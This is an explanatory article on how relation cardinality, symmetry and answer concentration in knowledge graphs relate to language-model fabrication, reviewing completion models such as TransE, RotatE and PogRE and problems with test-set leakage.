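# Relation cardinality and structure as predictors of fabricated facts in language models

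## Facts as triples, types of relation, and what counts as fabrication

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions using patterns learned from their training text. When that text contained nothing about the subject of a question, a model can output "I don't know" or a made-up answer. Researchers usually call the made-up answer a hallucination and often report one hallucination rate for a whole model. That rate combines different kinds of fact, such as a building's country, a scientist's prizes and a company's chief executive. These facts differ in how many right answers they allow and how easily someone could guess them, which may affect where a model makes things up.

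Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented a building and a company for an experiment in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, so a refusal was the only right reply to questions about them. They still received the answer "United States" to "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Golan Vekstein" to "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" Which question is a model more likely to answer?

A model might fabricate a building's country more readily than a company's chief executive, because there are only about two hundred countries and a handful of them contain many of the buildings that people write about. A model with no record of the company would have to make up the executive's name from scratch. But it could also fabricate the executive more readily, since every company has somebody in charge and first names and surnames are plentiful. Deciding between these guesses requires measuring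 each relation, which first requires some definitions.

### Triples and knowledge graphs

The basic unit is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Many papers use "head" and "tail" for subject and object, and "predicate" or "property" for relation. The object can be another entity, such as a city, or a plain value, such as the year 1867. A question is a triple with one place left blank, so the first opening question becomes (Tedoso Hall, country, ?).

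A knowledge graph is a finite collection of triples. Wikidata, a volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia, is one of the largest public knowledge graphs, with over 100 million items according to Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*. Researchers use such graphs as answer keys by turning a stored triple into a question and comparing the model's reply with the stored object.

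One weakness of these graphs as an answer key is that they hold almost only positive statements. Most have no way to record that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics. A reader therefore has to decide whether a missing triple is false (the closed-world assumption) or unknown (the open-world assumption). If a graph lists Poland as Marie Curie's citizenship and has no triple about Australia, a closed-world reader asked whether she was an Australian citizen answers "no", and an open-world reader answers "unknown".

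The open-world reader can never answer "no", while the closed-world reader makes mistakes wherever the graph has gaps. There are many gaps because the source documents are incomplete, automatic extraction misses statements, and human editors run out of time. In a small example graph from Razniewski and colleagues, Marie Curie's entry leaves out her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

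The difficulty is more serious for research on fabrication than for most uses of a graph. A model ought to abstain on questions that have no answer, but researchers can't identify those questions from missing triples, even though they can get right answers from stored ones.

### Recalling, misremembering, fabricating and abstaining

A model *recalls* a fact when its training text contained the fact and it gives the right object. It *misremembers* when the text contained the fact but the model gets it wrong, for example by saying that Marie Curie was born in Paris, where she worked. It *fabricates* when it states a specific answer as fact with no knowledge to support it, as with Tedoso Hall. It *abstains* when it gives no specific answer and says that it does not know or that no answer exists.

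What a model learned in training can support a triple that no training document states. If it learned that someone was born in California, that fact gives good grounds for naming the United States as the person's country of birth. A triple counts as fabricated when nothing the model learned gives such grounds.

An outside observer cannot see these distinctions directly. For questions about real subjects, Lu and colleagues compare each reply with a stored object and label it correct, hallucination or refusal. Each group is a mixture. Correct replies include recalled facts and lucky guesses, while wrong ones include faulty memories, unlucky guesses and sometimes true answers that the dataset lacks. When they asked about the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one reply was "Salomon Menuhin", a person of whom there is no public record. The surname is right, but the reply alone does not show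 whether the model garbled something it had learned or added a likely first name.

Refusals can also have different causes. According to Lu and colleagues, the model may have learned nothing about the subject, it may have learned about the subject from data that lacked the particular triple, or the triple may have appeared in training without being learned. An invented subject removes most of this uncertainty, because there is nothing to recall or misremember, so every specific answer is a fabrication.

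Two measures follow, one for each kind of question.

Fabrication rate = specific answers ÷ questions on which abstention was right

Answered-case accuracy = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)

Suppose a model gets 200 questions about invented halls and names a country in 150 of them. Its fabrication rate is 75%. Suppose it then gets 200 questions about real halls, answers 120 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines the other 40. Its answered-case accuracy is 120 ÷ 160, also 75%. That figure excludes refusals, so a model can raise it by declining hard questions. The two measures can vary independently. A relation on which both are high deserves particular attention because the model is usually right when it answers questions about real subjects but rarely declines questions about invented ones.

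Some fabrications are also *confident*, which here means stated without hedging. "Tedoso Hall is in the United States" is confident, while "I am not sure, but it may be in the United States" is hedged. Lu and colleagues used a second language model to label the replies, and it counted any specific value as a hallucination, however tentative the wording. Their rates are therefore an upper limit on confident fabrication. The difference may be small, because their main instruction to the models was to answer with a single short phrase, which leaves little room for a hedge.

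Confidence in this sense refers to wording, which may not match the probability the model assigned to the answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Under greedy decoding, the setting that Lu and colleagues used, the program always picks the most probable piece. If "United States" had a probability of 0.3 and fifty other countries shared the remaining 0.7, the output would still be an unhedged "United States". The wording would not show that the model had given the answer less than an even chance. A model can also hedge an answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.95. Studies that measure confidence by probability can therefore reach different results from studies that measure it by wording.

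### How many objects and how many subjects

Relation cardinality is how many objects a subject can have under a relation and how many subjects an object can have. In a label such as "one-to-many", the first term refers to subjects and the second to objects.

| Cardinality | One subject has | One object has | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | one object | one subject | capital of: a city and its country |
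| One-to-many | many objects | one subject | mother of: a woman and her children |
| Many-to-one | one object | many subjects | place of birth: people and their birthplace |
| Many-to-many | many objects | many subjects | cast member: films and their actors |

A landmark normally stands in one country, and a company normally has one chief executive, so each of the opening questions normally has one right answer. The two relations differ in how many subjects share an object. Thousands of landmarks share a country, but few companies share a chief executive, so country is many-to-one and chief executive is close to one-to-one. The number of right answers per question does not capture this difference.

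Real relations rarely fit the table exactly, so researchers classify them by averages. The customary rule goes back to Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, a 2013 paper on predicting missing triples. For each relation one computes two numbers:

objects per subject = triples ÷ distinct subjects

subjects per object = triples ÷ distinct objects

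Each side of a relation gets the label "one" if its average is below 1.5 and "many" otherwise. For example, a graph might record that Marie Curie, Alfred Tarski and Benoit Mandelbrot were born in Warsaw and Albert Einstein in Ulm. These four triples have four subjects and two objects, so they average 1 object per subject and 2 subjects per object, which correctly makes place of birth many-to-one. In Bordes and colleagues' example, a relation with 1.2 subjects per object and 3.2 objects per subject is one-to-many.

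The rule divided the relations in FB15k, a test set they took from the Freebase knowledge graph, into four classes of similar size: 26.2% were one-to-one, 22.7% one-to-many, 28.3% many-to-one and 22.8% many-to-many. A study that tests only single-answer questions would leave out much of such a graph.

The threshold is a convention, and versions of it differ slightly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *HousE*, specify that an average of exactly 1.5 counts as many. Bhowmik and de Melo (2020), in *Explainable Link Prediction for Emerging Entities in Knowledge Graphs*, use only two classes, to-many and to-one, and base them on the ratio of target entities to source entities. Taken literally, that ratio can classify a relation differently than the average does. If three films each feature the same three actors, the average is three objects per film, but the ratio of three targets to three sources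 is 1, so the relation counts as to-one. Classes from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used different versions.

An average also hides variation between subjects. Suppose 900 people have one citizenship each and 100 have five. The average is 1.4, so citizenship is labelled a single-answer relation, even though a tenth of the people have several. An answer key that stores one citizenship per person would mark four of their five correct answers wrong. Keeping the two averages, and ideally the full counts, alongside the label is safer.

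### Relations with no object

The averages also cover only subjects that have at least one triple, so they can never fall below 1 and don't reflect subjects with no object. City of death therefore looks like an ordinary many-to-one relation, although no living person has a city of death. Relations under which some subjects correctly have no object, such as city of death, spouse and child, are null-valued.

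A relation's null share, measured separately, is the fraction of eligible subjects that have no object. For city of death, the eligible subjects should be people, since counting companies would inflate the share without adding information about the relation.

Because graphs have gaps, a raw count of missing values gives only an upper limit on the null share. Suppose a graph lists 1,000 people and a city of death for 300 of them. The raw null share is 70%. If dates of death show that 500 of the 1,000 have died, then 200 people have a city of death that nobody entered, and the true null share is 50%. A model that names a city of death for a living person without hedging has fabricated it, but a city named for one of the 200 could be correct and missing from the graph. A careful test would therefore draw its no-answer questions only from the 500 people known to be alive.

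A living person, who has no city of death, also differs from an invented subject such as Tedoso Hall, although a model should abstain in both cases. The model may have a lot of information about the living person, and the best reply is that no answer exists, whereas the best reply about the invented hall is that the model has no information. A model may handle one of these cases correctly and fail at the other.

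### Symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and composition

Relation patterns concern what else must be true once a triple is true. Four of them recur in the research on knowledge graphs, and Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, define them in essentially this way:

- A relation *r* is symmetric if (a, *r*, b) implies (b, *r*, a). If Marie is married to Pierre, then Pierre is married to Marie.
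- It is antisymmetric if (a, *r*, b) rules out (b, *r*, a). If Marie is the mother of Irène, then Irène is not the mother of Marie. Mathematicians would call this property asymmetry.
- Two relations are inverses if (a, *r*, b) implies (b, *r′*, a). "Parent of" and "child of" state the same facts from opposite ends.
- A relation *r* is a composition of *r₁* and *r₂* if (a, *r₁*, b) and (b, *r₂*, c) together imply (a, *r*, c). Bhowmik and de Melo give the example of a person born in California, which lies in the United States, and who was therefore born in the United States.

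These patterns matter for fabrication because they determine which answers a model has grounds to give. If a relation is symmetric and the model learned the triple in one direction, the answer in the other direction is supported, and a refusal would be a failure to use what the model learned. Without such a pattern, the same inference would be a guess.

One can detect a pattern in data by treating it as an if-then rule and counting cases. *Support* is the number of cases in which the "if" part holds. *Confidence* is the share of those cases in which the "then" part also holds, and has nothing to do with confident wording. If a graph contains 100 marriage triples, the support for symmetry is 100. If 98 of the triples also appear in reverse, confidence is 98%, which is above the 97% threshold that Ali and colleagues apply. If editors entered the reverse for only 80, confidence is 80%, and the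 procedure no longer lists marriage as symmetric, even though marriage itself has not changed.

Support is worth reporting along with confidence because a rule can reach 100% confidence by accident. Three triples that all appear in reverse, for example, are weak evidence for a rule. For composition, support is the number of chains, which are pairs of triples that share a middle entity. If a graph records the city of birth of 50 people and the country of each city, it contains 50 chains. If it also lists the matching country of birth for 45 of those people, confidence is 90%.

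A figure of 90% could mean that the rule has no exceptions but a tenth of the records are missing, or that the records are complete but the rule fails one time in ten. Place of birth and nationality are an example of the second case. Bhowmik and de Melo note that one can often help to answer a question about the other, but plenty of people hold the nationality of a country where they were not born. A model that infers nationality from birthplace is relying on a tendency, so its answer has weaker support than one derived from a strict rule. The point at which such an inference becomes fabrication is a matter of judgment, and a study has to define that point before it scores replies.

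Ali and colleagues ran the detection on three test graphs. In FB15k-237, a later version of the Freebase sample with 237 relations, they found 205 antisymmetric relations, 147 compositions and 3 symmetric relations. Antisymmetric relations also outnumbered symmetric ones in the other two graphs, which have fewer relations. The counts were 7 and 3 in WN18RR, which comes from the dictionary database WordNet, and 30 and 2 in YAGO3-10, which draws mostly on Wikipedia. They detected no inverse relations, which they explain by noting that the makers of FB15k-237 and WN18RR had deliberately removed them.

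Antisymmetric relations are so common because most relations join different types of thing. A city cannot have a person as its place of birth, for example, so the reverse triple never occurs. Symmetry can arise only where subject and object are of the same type. Measured antisymmetry is therefore weak evidence about the logic of a relation. Gaps in the graph make it weaker still, because the confidence for antisymmetry is the share of triples whose reverse is absent. A graph that stores each marriage once, under the first spouse's name, would give marriage a perfect score for antisymmetry, although the relation is symmetric.

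### How concentrated the answers are

Cardinality does not measure how unevenly subjects are distributed across objects. Two relations may each average 50 subjects per object, but in one, half of all subjects may share a single object. This unevenness matters a great deal when a model has no information about the subject, because a common answer is then a good guess.

Answer concentration can be measured in several ways. The simplest is the top share, the fraction of subjects that have the most common object. A fuller measure is entropy, which takes in the whole distribution:

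H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the n different objects, and ln is the natural logarithm. H is zero when every subject has the same object, and it grows as the answers spread out. Its units are hard to picture, so people often convert H into the effective number of answers, exp(H), which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. For example, if four answers each apply to a quarter of the subjects, exp(H) is 4.

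If seven of ten landmarks are in the United States and one each is in France, Italy and Japan, the countries' shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

- The common answer contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.25.
- Each rare answer contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.23, and the three together about 0.69.
- H is therefore about 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6.

The list has four countries, but it is about as hard to guess from as a list of 2.6 equally common ones.

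The measures can disagree. If the top share stays at 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 is divided among thirty countries with 0.01 each, the effective number of answers rises to about 5.1. But normalized entropy, usually H divided by the logarithm of the number of different objects, falls from 0.68 to 0.48, because it compares each distribution with an even spread over its own list of objects. A claim that concentration predicts fabrication thus depends on which measure a study used.

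Lu and colleagues compute four such statistics for each relation: the number of different objects, the top share, normalized entropy and the effective number. They use the stored objects rather than the models' replies. If they used the replies, a model that answered "United States" to everything would make any relation look concentrated, and the predictor would already contain the behavior it is meant to predict.

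The effective number also depends on sample size, so relations can be compared on it only if their samples are of similar size. It can never exceed the number of triples. Fifty companies with different chief executives give 50, and five hundred give 500. For countries, the figure soon levels off as the sample grows.

High accuracy on a concentrated relation is poor evidence of knowledge. A model that knows nothing about any individual landmark and always replies "United States" would have an answered-case accuracy of 70% on the ten landmarks above, but a fabrication rate of 100% on invented ones. If it gave the same name for every chief executive, it would score close to zero on real companies, and anyone checking the answers would notice at once. A fair comparison subtracts the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

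### Where classification goes wrong

All of these numbers come from imperfect graphs, and the errors do not always cancel out. *SimKGC* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies the 1.5 rule to a large extract from Wikidata and lists "child" among the one-to-many relations, although every child has two parents. Marie and Pierre Curie each had the daughters Irène and Ève, which makes four triples over two subjects and two objects. With 2 objects per subject and 2 subjects per object, the relation is many-to-many. Without Pierre's two triples, it becomes one-to-many. "Child" probably gets that label in the Wikidata extract because many children there have only one recorded parent.

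Gaps in the graph also make true answers look false. Wang and colleagues built a system that predicts missing triples, then gave human annotators a random sample of 100 predictions that the standard scoring had marked wrong. On average, the annotators judged 49% correct and 34% wrong, and could not decide on the other 17%. The share judged correct was 24% when the system had to supply the object and 74% when it had to supply the subject. A question that asks for the subject, such as "Who was born in St. Louis?", can have many right answers, and the graph holds only some of them.

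Those predictions came from a system that ranks candidates, so the percentages do not carry over to language models that write free text. But in both cases, when a relation has many right answers, an incomplete answer key will make some of them look like fabrications. Many-answer relations could show a high error rate for that reason alone.

Some apparent errors are correct answers given at a different level of detail from the stored fact. For example, one stored triple places the Rest Plaus Historic District in New York, and the system answered "Marbletown", the town in New York where the district lies. Exact-match scoring therefore penalizes relations, such as location, that can be answered correctly at several levels of detail.

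A count from outside the graph can sometimes show that a missing fact is false. Razniewski and colleagues describe methods that look for sentences giving a total, for example that 218 people have received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and compare it with the number of winners in the graph. If the two match, anyone missing from the graph's list did not win. This does not work for a relation like "hobby", which has no definite number of objects. One of Albert Einstein's hobbies was playing the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate also qualifies. Neither the cardinality of "hobby" nor a model's error rate on it therefore means very much.

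Facts that change over time cause further errors. A company has one chief executive today but may have had six since its founding. A graph that stores all six without dates will classify the relation as to-many, while one that stores only the current name will classify it as to-one and become outdated at the next appointment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their own labels, because for relations such as occupation or chief executive, a reply that differs from the stored object may be a valid alternative or may have been true at another time. Changes over time also affect rules that combine relations. Warsaw is now in Poland but was in the Russian Empire when Marie Curie was born there in 1867, so a rule that combines city of birth with the city's present country can give an answer that a historian would reject.

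A cardinality label holds for only one direction of a relation. "Where was Marie Curie born?" has one answer, but "Who was born in Warsaw?" has thousands. Reversing the question swaps the two averages, so many-to-one becomes one-to-many. Wang and colleagues add an inverse triple for every stored one, so that their system always predicts the last place in a triple. The other measurements also have to be redone for the reversed question, because its answers come from the other column of the data. For example, "Who is the chief executive of this company?" nearly always has an answer if the company is real, but "Which company does this person run?" has none for almost everybody, so a relation with hardly any nulls becomes one with mostly nulls.

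## What knowledge graph completion predicts about difficult relations

Cardinality, patterns and answer concentration describe a relation but don't measure how hard questions about it are. Knowledge graph completion, the task of predicting triples missing from a graph, offers some evidence of that difficulty. Researchers have built completion programs for more than a decade, and several groups have reported accuracy separately for each kind of relation. Simple algebra explains why some of these programs fail on one-to-many or symmetric relations. Language models might have trouble with the same relations, but the comparison needs care because language models can decline to answer, whereas completion programs normally answer every question.

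### How an embedding model scores a triple

Most completion programs are embedding models, which store a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and relation in the graph. A score function turns the three vectors of a triple into a number that measures how plausible the triple is. To answer (Marie Curie, place of birth, ?), the program tries every entity as the object, scores each resulting triple and sorts the entities by score.

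Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until stored triples score higher than corrupted ones. The program makes a corrupted triple by replacing the subject or the object of a stored triple with a random entity, as in (Marie Curie, place of birth, Ulm). Knowledge graphs contain almost no negative statements, so the program treats corrupted triples as false.

This assumption is riskier for some cardinalities than for others. Replacing Warsaw with any other city makes the triple false, but replacing Marie Curie with Alfred Tarski produces another true one. Ali and colleagues describe a common remedy, in which the program replaces the subject with this probability and otherwise replaces the object:

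objects per subject ÷ (objects per subject + subjects per object)

The small graph of births in Warsaw and Ulm had 1 object per subject and 2 subjects per object, so the program would replace the subject a third of the time. It would still train against some true triples, but fewer.

To test a program, researchers hide some true triples and check where the hidden answer ranks in the sorted list. The usual summary is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank. If the hidden answer comes first on one question and fourth on another, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + ¼) ÷ 2 = 0.625, or 62.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Hits@10 is the share of questions on which the hidden answer is in the top ten.

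### Why TransE fails on one-to-many and symmetric relations

The 2013 paper by Bordes and colleagues that introduced the 1.5 rule also introduced TransE, an embedding model that treats a relation as a step from the subject to the object:

h + r = t

Here h, r and t are the vectors of the subject, relation and object. The closer h + r is to t, the more plausible the triple.

Suppose Marie Curie's vector is (2, 1) and the vector of "mother of" is (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 4). TransE can fit the triples for both daughters perfectly only by placing Irène and Ève at that same point:

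t₁ = h + r = t₂

If two entities have the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the score of any triple. Irène won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and Ève did not, but the model would score "Irène won" and "Ève won" equally. Many-to-one relations likewise force subjects that share an object to have the same embedding, because h₁ = t − r = h₂. *LineaRE* (Peng and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of *Titanic*, which would push the embeddings of its actors Leonardo DiCaprio and Kate Winslet together.

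A symmetric relation causes a different failure. If Marie is married to Pierre and Pierre to Marie, then h + r = t and t + r = h. Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r must be zero and the spouses must be at the same point. Every other symmetric relation would also have a zero vector, so the model could not distinguish "married to" from "shares a border with".

These results assume that the model fits every triple exactly. Real training only approximates that fit, so the sisters would end up close together rather than at one point. The harm depends on how well the model is trained as well as on the formula.

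### What DistMult and RotatE changed

DistMult, a later model, multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. With the subscripts now numbering the coordinates, its score is:

h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

DistMult can give several objects high scores without placing them at the same point. But it computes scores by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order, so swapping subject and object never changes the score. For example, "Marie is the mother of Irène" and "Irène is the mother of Marie" get the same score.

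False reversals do little damage when the two places in a triple take different types of entity. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng et al., 2019) notes that DistMult gives the same score to (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama), but the second triple is easy to reject because a country has no nationality. On FB15k, where most relations join different types, DistMult reached a mean reciprocal rank of 79.8, about the same as the 79.7 for RotatE, the model the paper introduces. On WN18, a WordNet sample in which nearly every entity is a word, DistMult scored 79.7 and RotatE 94.9. This suggests that reversal errors matter most for relations such as "parent of", where either entity could fill either place.

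RotatE replaces TransE's step with a rotation. Each coordinate of an entity is a complex number, which one can picture as a point on a plane, and a relation turns that point around the origin by a fixed angle. The patterns become simple facts about angles:

- For a symmetric relation, turning twice must lead back to the start, so each angle is 0 or 180 degrees. With a half turn, husband and wife can stay at different points.
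- Inverse relations turn in opposite directions. If "parent of" turns a coordinate by 50 degrees, "child of" turns it by −50 degrees.
- Composed relations add their angles. If "born in the city" turns a coordinate by 30 degrees and "city in the country" by 45, then "born in the country" turns it by 75.

Sun and colleagues checked whether ordinary training produces these angles. In a model trained only on triples from WN18, the angles for "similar to" clustered at 0 and 180 degrees, but those for the non-symmetric relation "hypernym" (a more general word, as "flower" is to "sunflower") did not. The angles for "hypernym" and its inverse, "hyponym", added up to 0 or 360 degrees.

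RotatE's rotation still sends each subject to a single point, so like TransE, it has trouble when a subject has several objects. Peng and Zhang's LineaRE gives each relation an offset and separate weights for the subject and the object. If the weights and offset are all zero in a coordinate, that coordinate has no effect on the relation, so two objects can differ there. Peng and Zhang summarize what each model can represent, including ComplEx, a version of DistMult that uses complex numbers to distinguish a triple from its reverse.

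| Model | Symmetric | Antisymmetric | Inverse | Composed | Several subjects or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| DistMult | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| ComplEx | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RotatE | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LineaRE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Results by cardinality

If the formulas were the main source of difficulty, models with a "yes" in the last column should handle questions with many answers about as well as other questions. Sun and colleagues tested three models on FB15k and reported the results for each direction separately. The table shows the models' mean reciprocal ranks, with an everyday question to illustrate each case.

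| Hidden answer | Everyday example | TransE | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only subject (one-to-many) | Who is Irène's mother? | 91.2 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| The only object (many-to-one) | Where was Marie Curie born? | 89.4 | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| One of many objects (one-to-many) | Who is a child of Marie Curie? | 56.1 | 66.1 | 61.1 |
| One of many subjects (many-to-one) | Who was born in Warsaw? | 42.4 | 54.3 | 46.5 |

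ComplEx can represent several objects, and it beat the other two models by 5 to 12 points on questions with many answers. But it still did far worse on those questions than on questions with a single answer, so the formula explains only part of the gap.

Some of the difficulty also comes from training. In older published results, TransE put the hidden answer in the top ten on 18.2% of the questions that asked for one of many subjects. Sun and colleagues raised this to 56.7% without changing the formula, by retraining TransE with a method that gives more weight to the false triples the model scores as most plausible. A model's error rate is therefore hard to predict from its formula alone, even though the formula shows what the model cannot fit exactly.

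Gaps in the graph also lower these scores. Before ranking the hidden answer, researchers remove the other right answers recorded in the graph, so Alfred Tarski cannot lower Marie Curie's rank when the question is who was born in Warsaw. They cannot remove right answers that are missing from the graph. When Wang and colleagues tested their system, SimKGC, on who was born in St. Louis, the hidden answer was Timothy P. Green. SimKGC named the boxer William Douglas Guthrie, whose description gives the same birthplace, and the answer counted as an error. If a program ranked nine such people above Green, it would score only a tenth of a point on the question, even though all ten names were right. A question with only one right answer cannot lose points this way.

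SimKGC is closer to a chatbot than the other systems because it works from text. One copy of the language model BERT turns the subject's description and the relation's name into a vector, another does the same for each candidate's description, and the system picks the candidate with the most similar vector. Wang and colleagues tested it on Wikidata5M, a large extract from Wikidata, using entities absent from its training data. The mean reciprocal rank was 83.5 for one-to-one relations, 80.0 for many-to-one, 71.1 for one-to-many and 54.7 for many-to-many.

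These figures come from a relatively easy task in which the system ranked only 7,475 entities. Its overall score fell from 71.4 to 35.8 when it had to rank about 4.6 million. Each figure also averages the two directions of a relation, so the one-to-many and many-to-one scores each mix an easy question with a hard one. The 80.0 is therefore not the score for questions like "Where was Marie Curie born?" alone.

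Text-based systems introduced a new kind of error, which occurs regardless of a relation's cardinality. They tend to return the subject itself as the answer, because its description overlaps most with the question. When Wang and colleagues used the subject as an example of a wrong answer during training, the share of questions answered correctly at the first attempt rose from 39.5% to 60.7%.

To-many relations can even be easier to predict than to-one relations. Bhowmik and de Melo built a program that answers by walking up to three steps through the graph, and tested it on entities that were not in its training data. On NELL-995, a sample from the NELL knowledge graph, it scored 78.5 on to-one relations and 41.4 on to-many relations. On WN18RR the order reversed, with 30.1 on to-one and 60.8 on to-many. They point out that the scoring penalizes valid alternative answers on to-many relations,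 which makes the reversal more surprising.

They don't explain this, but symmetry may be one reason. Many words in WN18RR have symmetric relations such as "also see", and the program can answer a question about a symmetric relation from the reverse triple if the graph contains it. Ali and colleagues also found that symmetric relations tend to be easier than antisymmetric and composed ones across three datasets. A relation with many objects could therefore be easy if the graph already contains the reverse triple.

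### How repeated facts inflated the scores

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that 70% of the test triples in FB15k had a reverse in the training data, as did 93% of those in WN18. Freebase had created many of the FB15k pairs automatically by storing each new fact in both directions. A program could therefore receive credit for predicting that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw when its training data already contained "Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie".

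Akrami and colleagues wrote a simple program that only looked for reversed relations. Its top answer was right on 71.6% of the FB15k questions and 96.4% of the WN18 questions. The best embedding models reached 73.8% and 94.6%. RotatE's mean reciprocal rank was 47.6 on WN18RR, which leaves out the reverse triples, compared with 95 on WN18.

Removing the reverses also changed which model looked best. On FB15k, ComplEx put the hidden answer in the top ten 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for TransE. On FB15k-237, which omits the reverses, TransE led 47.5% to 42.3%. A formula that seems to handle relations better than another may therefore be better at copying reversed facts.

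The results by cardinality for TransE, ComplEx and RotatE come from the leaky FB15k, so they carry the same risk. Many-to-many relations made up 75% of its test triples and one-to-one relations only 1.4%, so the overall scores mostly describe many-to-many relations. RotatE scored above 80 on those relations in both directions, but they were SimKGC's weakest class. Leaked answers may explain some of that difference, although the two tests also used different graphs and systems.

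Duplicate relations leak answers by repeating entity pairs in the same order instead of in reverse. In YAGO3-10, "is affiliated to" and "plays for" largely repeat each other and make up more than 63% of the test set. RotatE scored 61.2 on these two relations and 30.4 on the rest.

### Questions that need no knowledge of the subject

Some relations are easy to predict because every subject of a certain kind has the same objects. Akrami and colleagues call these Cartesian product relations and found 142 among the 1,345 relations in FB15k. Their example is the "position" relation for sports teams. Every team in the National Football League has a quarterback, so a program can fill in a team's positions from its league alone. On nine relations of this kind, a rule that gave every subject all the usual objects ranked the hidden answer in the top ten 98.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for TransE.

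Mixing such questions with harder ones can make results misleading. On FB15k, ConvE, a neural network embedding model, scored 94.8 on duplicate relations, 88.1 on Cartesian product relations, 72 on reverse relations and 44.4 on everything else.

Bhowmik and de Melo tested ConvE on new entities, giving each one a random vector so that the model had no information about the subject of a question. Its top answer was still right on 32.5% of the NELL-995 questions and 20.0% of those from FB15k-237, but on only 1.1% of those from WN18RR. The correct answers must have come from the relation and from how common each object was. These probably helped less on WN18RR because its answers are spread over thousands of words.

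RotatE scored zero on all three datasets under the same conditions, because turning a random point by a fixed angle gives another random point. Neither program had information about the subjects, so ConvE's results show that a relation can be easy to complete because a program can answer without that information.

### Why a model applies a rare pattern everywhere

Models often score better on completion tests when they apply a pattern widely. In one test that Sun and colleagues used, the model had to infer a country's region from a neighbor's. RotatE scored a perfect 1.00 and ComplEx scored 0.57. But neighboring countries are only usually in the same region. Egypt, for example, is in Africa and borders Israel, which is in Asia. A model that handles composition well, chaining relations like these, may apply a rule to cases where the rule is wrong.

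Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, show that a single example can be enough to cause this. They derive the result for a model called PairRE, but it is easier to follow in TransE. Suppose the graph contains a chain from x to y to z and also a direct link from x to z:

x + r₁ = y, y + r₂ = z, x + r₃ = z

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives r₁ + r₂ = r₃. This equation contains no entities, so it holds for the whole graph. Wherever r₁ and r₂ form another chain, the model will predict r₃ between its ends.

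Two film patterns from FB15k-237 show how unreliable such inferences can be. The first implies that if a film's writer acted in another film, that other film is a prequel to the one they wrote. The graph contains 74 such chains, but it contains the implied prequel link for only 13 of them. The second implies that a person who directed a film with a prequel also acted in the prequel. The graph contains that acting link for only 22 of 1,895 chains.

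Kim and Kim contrast these local patterns with "universal" ones, such as inferring a person's nationality from their country of birth. This conclusion appears for 1,082 of 1,422 chains, or 76%. The term "universal" overstates what is only a tendency, and 76% is well below Ali and colleagues' 97% threshold.

Most composition patterns in FB15k-237 are rare. Of the 5,873 patterns Kim and Kim counted, 65% had ten or fewer examples and 26% had only one.

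To measure the problem, they collected the conclusions that a pattern would produce and compared those in the graph with those missing from it. All the models in the comparison use distances, so a smaller number means a more plausible triple:

over-generalization ratio = average distance of true conclusions ÷ average distance of false conclusions

A ratio near 1 means the model barely separates the two groups. On the two film patterns, the ratio was 0.927 for TransE, 0.921 for RotatE and 0.869 for PogRE, the model Kim and Kim propose. Across all patterns with ten or fewer examples, it was 0.851 for TransE, 0.749 for PairRE and 0.707 for PogRE.

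The ratio is imperfect because any triple missing from the graph counts as false. It also depends on factors other than the mechanism in the derivation. PairRE generalizes from one example just as TransE does, but its ratio on the wider set is much closer to PogRE's.

PogRE limits the spread of a pattern by giving each relation a full matrix, which can move different entities in different ways. For each pattern, let E be the difference between the matrix for the chain and the matrix for the direct link. An example involving the entity e requires only that

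E e = 0

In two dimensions, an example at (1, 0) makes E zero along that direction but leaves it unconstrained along (0, 1), so the pattern holds for some entities but need not hold for all. A second example at (0, 1) would make E zero everywhere.

In d dimensions, d linearly independent examples guarantee that a pattern applies everywhere, meaning that no example's vector is a combination of the others. PogRE also shifts its vectors, which adds one dimension, so the guarantee requires d + 1 independent examples. Kim and Kim used 1,500 dimensions for FB15k-237, and only 111 of its 5,873 composition patterns had more than 1,000 examples. A pattern can still spread with fewer examples than the guarantee requires. PogRE also limits how sharply its matrices can separate similar entities, so a pattern extends to entities close to those in the examples.

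Counting examples is still a crude way to judge whether a rule is valid. Marriage is always symmetric, but FB15k-237 has only 342 examples of this, too few for the guarantee. In YAGO3-10, 1,743 examples support the false rule that a city located in a country is that country's capital. PogRE did worse than an older model, CompoundE, on relations with few examples of a valid rule in two of three datasets. It also did worse on relations with many examples of an invalid rule. Its overall gains were small, with a mean reciprocal rank of 36.9 on FB15k-237 against 36.5 for the next best model.

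### Scores are not probabilities

A program that must answer every question could still be useful if its scores showed which answers to distrust. The scores would have to be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Ali and colleagues warn that an embedding model's score usually can't be read as a probability, because of how these models learn.

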